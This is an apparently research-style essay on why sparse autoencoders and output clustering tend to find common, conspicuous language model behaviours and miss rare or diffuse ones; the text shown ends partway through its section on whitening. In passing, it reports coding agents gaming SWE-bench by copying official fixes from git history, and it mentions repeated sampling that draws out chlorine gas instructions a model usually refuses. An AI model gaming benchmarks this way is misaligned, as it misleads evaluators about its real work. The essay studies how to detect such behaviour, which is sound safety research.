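# Frequency and salience bias in the unsupervised discovery of language model behaviours

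## How unsupervised methods look for a model's behaviours

Unsupervised behaviour discovery means searching for a language model's behaviours without deciding beforehand which ones to look for. In most model testing, someone thinks of a behaviour, such as flattering the user or writing insecure code, and builds a test for it. Such a test rarely turns up anything its builder had not thought of. Unsupervised methods instead start from a large amount of data, either the model's outputs or the numbers inside it as it runs, and sort the data into recurring patterns. A person or another model then names the patterns and judges them.

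Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, give an example of why unsupervised methods are useful. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents repair known software bugs, some agents ran "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the history. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it routine. It recognised the cheat only after they gave it the report describing the problem. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for reading a model's internals without labels, have an advantage in listing concepts that nobody had specified. If the researcher can already name the concept, simple methods such as logistic regression or plain prompting tend to detect it better.

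However, these methods tend to find common and conspicuous behaviours first, and they may miss others entirely. Knowing what each method does with its data helps show where that could happen.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, which later layers use. A feature is a property that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred the last.

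The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because they seldom occur together.

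Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Because of superposition, one neuron may respond to several unrelated features, so inspecting neurons one at a time is not enough. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in data, is also inadequate because it yields at most as many directions as there are dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder that zeroes negative values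 recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A method for recovering features therefore needs more directions than dimensions, and some nonlinearity.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents, and the number of latents is the dictionary size.

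The encoder takes an activation x from one chosen layer, multiplies it by a matrix and sets every negative result to zero (the operation called ReLU). This gives a list z with one number per latent, which is how strongly that latent fires. Each latent also has a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds them up, which gives the rebuilt activation x̂:

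z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, the columns of D are the latents' directions, and b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of them to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could rebuild everything perfectly out of meaningless mixtures. The penalty raises the loss when many latents are active at once. The hope is that the description of an activation with the lowest loss will then be the one in terms of the model's own features. This isn't guaranteed, so it is useful to distinguish "latent" from "feature".

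In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. In the penalty, they multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions, without changing the rebuilt activations. In the largest dictionary about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million alive.

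A popular variant, TopK, does away with the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged. One reason for the change is that the penalty pulls all latents' strengths towards zero, including those that should be large. Another is that k sets the number of active latents directly, so researchers don't have to tune λ by trial and error. Training then optimises only reconstruction loss, apart from an auxiliary term that revives dead latents.

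Neither version contains a term for behaviour. A language model usually makes the link to behaviour afterwards, by comparing texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it does not and proposing a description of the difference.

### Output clustering and model diffing

Output clustering works from text and doesn't use the model's internals. A typical example is Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and k-means sorts the vectors into groups. A language model then reads samples from each group and writes a title for it. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with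 94% accuracy, against 5% for guessing. To protect privacy, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The approach also works on the individual steps of AI agents. In one case in *Taxi* (2026), a cluster of failed searches led to a broken tool that returned "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. Any one of these failures would have looked ordinary, but the cluster exposed the fault because it contained many similar ones.

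Model diffing is the search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models, such as a model before and after an update. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, using both models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' responses to each prompt, and clustering groups these into hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more". The other feeds all the responses through a single "reader" model with an SAE attached and picks out the latents whose firing rates differ most between the two sets. Comparison helps find uncommon behaviours, because a behaviour only needs to be more common in one model than in the other. Zhong and colleagues compared one model's coding actions with those of four others, and a cluster of "git log" commands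 stood out although it made up only 79 of that model's 4,006 actions.

### Two kinds of skew, three kinds of behaviour

Frequency is the share of tokens, responses or conversations in which a feature or behaviour occurs. Salience is how strongly a behaviour stands out in the signal that a method uses, regardless of how often it occurs. For a method based on activations, a salient feature accounts for a large share of the total variation in activations (its variance share). For a method based on text, salience depends mostly on how distinctive the wording is.

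Tables are an example of a salient behaviour. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the newer one used Markdown tables in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%. Both pipelines detected this change. The SAE pipeline described it as greater use of the pipe and hyphen characters that form these tables. Those characters are a lexical cue, meaning that they tend to accompany the behaviour (presenting information in a table) but are not the behaviour itself. Salience can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues point out that the raw text of agents' actions can group by software project, because project-specific vocabulary obscures what the agent was doing. They have a language model remove those details before clustering.

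Three kinds of behaviour fare badly under these skews.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied behaviours such as giving out instructions for making chlorine gas. Many queries had a small chance, often below 1 in 100, of producing the behaviour under study. Repeated sampling sometimes got useful instructions from a request that the model refused on most attempts.

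A diffuse behaviour is one whose evidence is spread weakly over many tokens or many directions. For example, Kempf and colleagues examined a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The change was present throughout the data, but no particular word marks an answer as short, and only the pipeline built on language models reported it.

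A context-dependent behaviour appears only under certain prompts or circumstances. The same researchers tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither pipeline found the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought it out, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

The categories overlap, and a context-dependent behaviour usually looks rare in a general sample. The distinction still matters when choosing how to search. More data of the same sort will eventually expose a behaviour that is rare everywhere, but choosing better prompts is a far more efficient way to find one that depends on context.

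### How much frequency matters

Two small calculations show the size of the handicap. The first concerns the SAE's loss and follows Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that features occupy perpendicular directions and that each latent is used for only one feature. Under these assumptions, the average loss is the sum, over all features, of each feature's frequency multiplied by the loss it causes when present.

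Take a feature that is present on a fraction p of tokens, with squared size m. If the SAE has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses it entirely, at a cost of m on the tokens where it is present and nothing elsewhere. Its contribution to the average loss is at most p × m. ("At most" because the constant offset b can absorb the feature's mean, which leaves p(1 − p)m, the feature's variance.)

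A feature active on one token in five, with a squared size (m) of 1, contributes up to 0.2. A feature active on one token in 100,000 contributes 0.00004 even if m = 4, which is 5,000 times less. To contribute 0.2, the rare feature would need m = 20,000.

When features are equally large, the best use of N latents is therefore to give one to each of the N most common features, and a bigger dictionary adds the next most common ones. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a latent. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average correction that training makes to an isolated feature's direction also scales with the feature's frequency, so the same error shrinks more slowly for a rare feature. Real features do overlap, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge,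 so the factor of 5,000 is a guide to the scale of the problem, not a prediction about any particular SAE.

The other calculation applies to any method that works from a sample of outputs. Jones and colleagues express the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once as one minus the product of the chances of not seeing it on each query. If the chance is p on every query, then over n queries this comes to

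1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one instance. More than nine times out of ten, the behaviour is absent from the data, so no analysis of that data will find it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one instance takes about 30,000 responses. Clustering needs more than one instance, and the chance of at least two in a sample of 1,000 is about 0.5%. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion responses would contain about 100,000 instances.

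The arithmetic can't explain all of the skew, since the retrained Qwen model gave short answers throughout the sample and the SAE pipeline still did not report them. Explanations differ on which step causes the skew. The dictionary may have too few latents, so that common features use them all. The loss may be the cause, because squared error depends on variance, and a direction can vary a lot while having little effect on what the model does. A code made of a few active latents per token may suit words better than behaviours that extend over a whole answer. The SAE's training data may contain too little of the relevant behaviour for any loss or dictionary size to help. In methods that use no SAE, the problem may be how they group the outputs.

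## The view that the dictionary is too small

The simplest explanation of the skew is that SAEs have too few latents to represent all of a model's features. On this view, the method is sound, and a bigger dictionary trained on more data would find the rarer features.

### The frequency threshold

The case for this view dates from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues checked how completely their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered certain families of concepts. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent fires on. This standard was fairly strict. An explanation that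 mentioned mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would barely pass.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found.

To see which concepts were missing, they took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose words with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies, and counted how often each word occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is crude, since a search for the element lead also picks up the verb. Nearly every frequently mentioned element had a latent, but the rarely mentioned ones did not. The other categories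 showed the same pattern, with the cut-off at a similar frequency.

The cut-off also moved with the size of the dictionary. In each of the three, a concept had a 50% chance of a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

| Latents | Dead | Alive | Frequency for a 50% chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
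| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and the rarest concepts it reached were only about 11 times rarer. Dead latents therefore caused some of the shortfall, and better training can reduce their number.

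*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar gap for a rare attribute in labelled photographs of birds. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed it, apparently because the SAE had seen too few examples to form a latent for it. The paper also found that scores for matching latents to concepts rose steadily with dictionary size, even for untrained SAEs, since more latents mean more chances of an accidental match. Measuring coverage by these scores could therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger dictionary, but accidental matches would not explain why, within one dictionary, common elements have latents and rare ones lack them.

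The cause is less certain. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so a word that was rare for the SAE was also rare for the model. The dictionary may have missed a feature the model had, or the model may never have formed a clear feature for a concept that was rare in its training data. More latents would help in the first case but do little in the second. Distinguishing the two would require training an SAE on text where the concept is far more common than it was in the model's training data. Specialised SAEs are trained this way to find rare features more efficiently.

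### What it would cost to go further

If the pattern holds, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents before it has a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It also needs more training data. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE may need some fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, in which case the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of features.

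The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so these two requirements multiply. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion, with data increased by the same factor of about 83, would take about 7,000 times the computation, assuming that the share of dead latents stays the same. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more computation than training the model had, and they called this untenable. They hoped for SAEs that need less computation, perhaps by using only part of the dictionary on each token, or for SAEs that learn rare features from less data.

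Chris Olah put the view most strongly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer. A model may also have features for individual passages it has memorised, and these would be rarer still. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter. They could be the great majority, and without a large gain in efficiency researchers might never be able to resolve the rarest.

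### How training allocates latents

The earlier calculation based on the work of Michaud and colleagues extends to features that use more than one latent. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i and nᵢ the number of latents devoted to it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the loss that remains when the feature is present, including the sparsity penalty. Under the same assumptions as before, the best SAE with N latents is the one that minimises

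Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present at a fixed size of 1. Its first latent reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where λ is the sparsity penalty for using the latent, and a second latent does not reduce it further. As before, N latents therefore go to the N most frequent features, one each.

The model also predicts how fast the loss falls. If feature frequencies follow a power law, with the i-th most common feature having a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), then summing over the features beyond the N-th gives a loss that falls as N^−α. The loss in real SAEs does fall roughly as a power of the number of latents. This is some evidence for the model, though other assumptions can produce the same curve.

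### Feature splitting

In real dictionaries, only some of the extra latents go to new features. Others divide an existing feature into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

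Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tried to measure the mixture. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A transferred latent that reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error added information, while one that increased the error duplicated something the SAE already represented. The angle between latents' directions predicted the outcome fairly well, so they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

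By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new relative to the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Random variation between training runs can't account for so many, because about 94% of latents had a counterpart when the researchers compared SAEs of equal size. Adding the new latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE had 768 extra latents, so most of the added capacity seems to have gone to new material. That supports the case for scale, but these dictionaries are tiny, and the proportion may be quite different with millions of latents.

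Splitting follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular pieces, one of length 3 and one of length 4. Two latents can rebuild it at a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent that points in the activation's direction can rebuild it at a penalty of 5. An SAE with latents to spare therefore does better with the single latent. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, could describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares, and activate only one at a time.

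Broad categories are hard to capture for a related reason. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one is firing. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary can't have both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires for every dog. It will contain either a latent for each breed or a "dog" latent that doesn't fire for labradors. The second arrangement is called absorption. Both arrangements make behaviours harder to find, because a common behaviour can end up as a dozen latents that each look rare, or as a latent that misses many of its instances.

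How long splitting continues depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Dorrell extends the argument about lengths 3 and 4 to show that, with a very weak penalty, splitting continues until every ray of data (every distinct direction from a central point) has its own latent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logical tasks, so the number of meaningful features was known. As the dictionary grew, the feature count kept rising with a weak penalty but levelled off when the penalty was strong enough. This is compatible with Dorrell's analysis, in which an extra latent stops being worthwhile once every activation's reconstruction error is below a limit set by the penalty, so a stronger penalty ends the splitting sooner.

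### Features that can absorb any number of latents

Splitting is a modest problem if each feature uses eleven latents instead of one, but a much bigger one if common features can keep using more latents indefinitely. Michaud and colleagues worry that some can.

Some features seem to be more than single directions. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in activation space, with Wednesday next to Thursday and Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Two perpendicular axes can describe any point on a circle, which takes four latents because latents can only be positive. But a point halfway between two axes needs both of them at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41, whereas a latent pointing directly at it has a penalty of 1. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by covering the circle with many latents that each fire on a short arc, which is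 called manifold tiling. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the SAEs used dozens of latents before the loss stopped improving. For hollow spheres in higher dimensions, they used at least 10,000.

To see what this does to the search for rare features, suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as n^−β when it has n latents. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so there is always a little more to gain. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which means that the last latent on each feature saves the same amount. That saving is approximately pᵢβnᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features gives

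nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

When β is below α, γ is greater than 1, and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite. Each common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of latents on feature i is proportional to N × i^−γ, and discovery stops at the feature where this drops to about one. The number of features discovered is therefore

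D(N) ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

When α is below β, the common features fill up early enough for D(N) to grow in proportion to N, as in the discrete case.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Ten times as many latents then give about 5.4 times as many features, and a thousand times as many give about 158 times. The most common feature takes up roughly 30% of the latents in a large dictionary.

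A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5 and β well below it. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents tiled the one manifold.

### Whether real dictionaries tile

The best reply to this worry comes from the same paper. Every point on a circle or hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, but real features vary in intensity. Olah had argued in the 2024 notes that if representations are linear, each point on a manifold should extend into a ray, with weaker versions of the feature nearer to zero. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs soon stopped devoting more latents to the feature, levelling off at around two per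 dimension, just enough for a positive and a negative latent along every axis. If real manifolds look like this, each takes up only a few latents.

Dorrell's result suggests that this reply may depend on the kind of SAE. Points on the same ray can share a latent, so variation in intensity doesn't require extra latents. A thick ring still has as many rays as a thin circle, though, so an ideal dictionary would tile both. The likely obstacle for a trained SAE is its encoder, which Dorrell's analysis leaves out. A latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's components passes a fixed cut-off. A strong activation some way off the latent's direction can pass the cut-off while a weak one exactly in line does not, so it is hard to restrict each latent to a narrow range of directions. A more flexible encoder might restore the tiling.

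Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate the two exponents. For β they measured about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. For α they measured how firing rates decline from the most to the least active latents in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, from which they suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is −(1+α), so these figures would seem to make α negative, in the range where tiling is harmless. Another method, which they call highly speculative, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34. With β at 0.05, an α of 0.07 would make tiling almost irrelevant, while an α of 0.34 would mean that ten times the latents yield about six times the features.

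The frequency threshold in Sonnet doesn't settle the question either. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature falls as N^−(1+α) when discovery keeps pace with the dictionary, and as N^−(1+β) when latents pile up on manifolds. A threshold that falls roughly as 1/N means that the smaller of α and β is close to zero, but either could be the smaller one. The extrapolation to a billion latents holds in both cases, but those latents would represent something like a billion features in the first case and far fewer in the second, with many features split across multiple latents.

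A more direct check is to look for pairs of latents that point in almost the same direction, which should be common if many latents tile one small manifold. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. They left open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

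Newer evidence makes that check less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes, or manifolds, for days, colours, temperatures and other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these manifolds changed the model's output smoothly, so the shapes are not just an artefact of plotting. The researchers then trained SAEs of five types and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that indicated the decade. The researchers call this dilution, because many overlapping latents share a job that a few could do. They also found that latents belonging to the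 same manifold need not point in similar directions, so the absence of near-parallel neighbours is weak evidence against tiling.

Dilution seems hard to reconcile with an early plateau at two latents per dimension. But Bhalla and colleagues compared only dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the activations, and they didn't measure how many rare features the diluted latents displaced. They showed that manifolds take up more latents than necessary, but not that the number keeps growing as the dictionary widens.

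The evidence on reconstruction error is better and covers a wide range of dictionary sizes. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers where the activations form more complicated shapes, and in the larger model a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in that rate. Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real layers, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly extra latents reduced error, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest dictionary, with almost none remaining for flat shapes.

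*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) divides the error of Gemma SAEs into features the dictionary lacks, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. SAEs had more difficulty learning the remainder, which suggests that it contains fewer undiscovered features of the ordinary kind. According to Zaher and colleagues, the remainder stays roughly constant over a tenfold increase in dictionary size. A large reconstruction error is therefore not by itself a sign that the dictionary needs more latents. Neither result, however, counts the features that larger dictionaries find.

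### Concepts without a latent of their own

A missing latent doesn't always mean missing information. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Combinations of latents could also represent Olah's coffee shops and the 40% of London boroughs that have no latent of their own. A model may store a café as a combination of a neighbourhood, a type of business and a few other properties, so how much it knows is weaker evidence of how many features it has than it seems.

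Leask and colleagues found that latents for very specific things can often be broken into parts. They took a dictionary of 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 units, on the latents' directions. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The decomposition accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions. But given only the descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A smaller dictionary may therefore cover more than its number of latents suggests. When the researchers used single latents to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, larger dictionaries were better for only some properties.

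For unsupervised discovery, though, a combination is much less useful than a dedicated latent. Someone who already has New York City in mind can check whether both latents fire, but someone looking through a list of latents for surprises will see a large city and a state, and has no reason to put them together. The SAE pipeline that Kempf and colleagues tested for model diffing has the same limitation, because it ranks latents one at a time by how much their firing rates differ. If a new behaviour is a rare combination of latents that are each common elsewhere, none of their rates will change much.

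One possible remedy is to search for groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. Without labels, the model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

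## The view that reconstruction rewards variance rather than use

Leaving a feature out of the dictionary increases the reconstruction error by an amount that depends on both the feature's frequency p and its squared size m. The view that dictionaries are too small mostly concerns p, but m varies too, and the features that a model relies on most are not necessarily the largest. An SAE trained on squared error will tend to learn large features before useful ones, and adding latents only lets it learn more features in the same order. Changing the order would require a different loss, or rescaling the activations before training.

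### Two features with the same role

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether features that a network uses equally can differ in size. They trained a small four-layer network to answer two yes-or-no questions about lists of 32 binary digits. The easy question asked for the value of one particular digit, and the hard one asked whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which no weighted sum of the digits can settle. The other 27 digits were noise. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on lists it had not seen. It produced both answers as weighted sums of the activations in its last hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles at that layer.

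To measure a feature's variance share, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value alone. If h is the activation with its mean subtracted, f is the feature's value and W is the best linear predictor, the share is

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − h‖² / E‖h‖²

In *Representation biases*, a later paper on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

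A search for the main directions in this network would have missed half of what it does. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Yet the hard feature's direction controlled the network's behaviour. Shifting activations along it flipped the answer to the hard question on every input without changing the answer to the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than flipping the easy answer did.

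Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs probably share this preference, because their loss is also a squared error. On the figures above, leaving out the easy feature would add about ten times as much error as leaving out the hard one. They did not test this on an SAE, and even a tiny SAE would have room for both features. The preference matters when latents are scarce, so this explanation mostly adds to the one about dictionary size.

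### Why the shares differ

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated.

The rest comes from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two routes use different intermediate results. No linear transformation turns one representation into the other. A simple linear feature has essentially one representation. Much of the activity that serves a nonlinear feature may therefore consist of intermediate results, which a regression on the final answer doesn't count. Feature-relevant variance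 spread this thinly is also hard to capture with a code that allows only a few active latents.

To check this, the researchers counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant digits, which covers any route to the answer. With ordinary training, a large gap remained. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished, so the two causes together seem to explain it.

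Frequency also had an effect. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair true in 50% of the examples and the other in only 10%. The rarer features explained less variance, although the network classified all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features effectively receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Some of the difference is arithmetic. The variance of an on-or-off feature is p(1 − p)m, so at equal size, a feature present in 10% of examples has 36% of the variance of one present in 50%. But if models also represent rare features more weakly, rarity reduces variance through m as well as p.

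### Whether language models do the same

The researchers found similar effects in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they trained to classify strings of letters, nested brackets and artificial English sentences. In the last layer before the output, features generally explained more variance if they were simpler, had to be output earlier in the answer, or had many possible values. For example, the identity of a sentence's subject explained much more variance than whether the subject was singular or plural.

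Variance share was an unreliable guide to a feature's role, but it did not always favour simpler features. In the part of the transformer that reads the input, the depth of the nested brackets explained the most variance, although it is one of the more complex features. One type of image classifier favoured shape over colour, even though colour was easier to learn. The frequency experiment and the experiment that closed the gap used only the small non-transformer networks, and all the models were tiny by current standards.

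*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early block of GPT-2, but reducing the activations to those two ruined the model's predictions. It also reports that in Mistral, the 128 directions with the most variance at a middle layer had only 4% overlap with the 128 that best predicted activations near the end of the model. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3% in a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Mistral 7B.

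This shows that a few very large directions are not enough to run a language model. It is weaker evidence that size and use are unrelated, because a direction can predict later activations without affecting the output much. The paper also defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and reports that average sensitivity is about the same in every direction. By that definition, variance would be a fair measure of importance.

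In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word. The features do differ in the computation they need, and their variance has real consequences, such as how large a disturbance it takes to change the network's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this objection, but answer that an analysis which reveals only some of the features a system uses gives a biased picture of it, whatever the reason. That seems right for anyone looking for unknown behaviours. High-variance features can still matter, though. The easy feature controlled half of the toy network's answers, and Fel and colleagues, whose study of an image classifier Lampinen and colleagues discuss, found that simpler features tended to matter more to the classifier's decisions.

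Ignoring variance completely would not help either. The toy network has two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. A method that gave every dimension equal weight would mostly describe noise.

### Whitening

The usual proposal for reducing the influence of variance is whitening, which rescales activations so that every principal direction has equal variance. It starts from the mean μ and the covariance matrix of a large sample of activations. The covariance matrix factors into VSVᵀ, where the columns of V are the principal directions and S holds the variance along each. The whitened activation is

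y = S^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − μ)

In words, whitening subtracts the mean, measures the activation along each principal direction, and divides by the standard deviation in that direction.

In an ideal case, whitening would remove the disadvantage of rare features. Suppose two features of size 1 lie along separate principal directions, one present on a fifth of tokens and the other on one token in 100,000. Their variances are 0.16 and about 0.00001, so the common feature matters about 16,000 times as much to squared error. Whitening rescales both to a variance of 1, which gives the common feature a size of 2.5 when it appears and the rare one a size of about 316.

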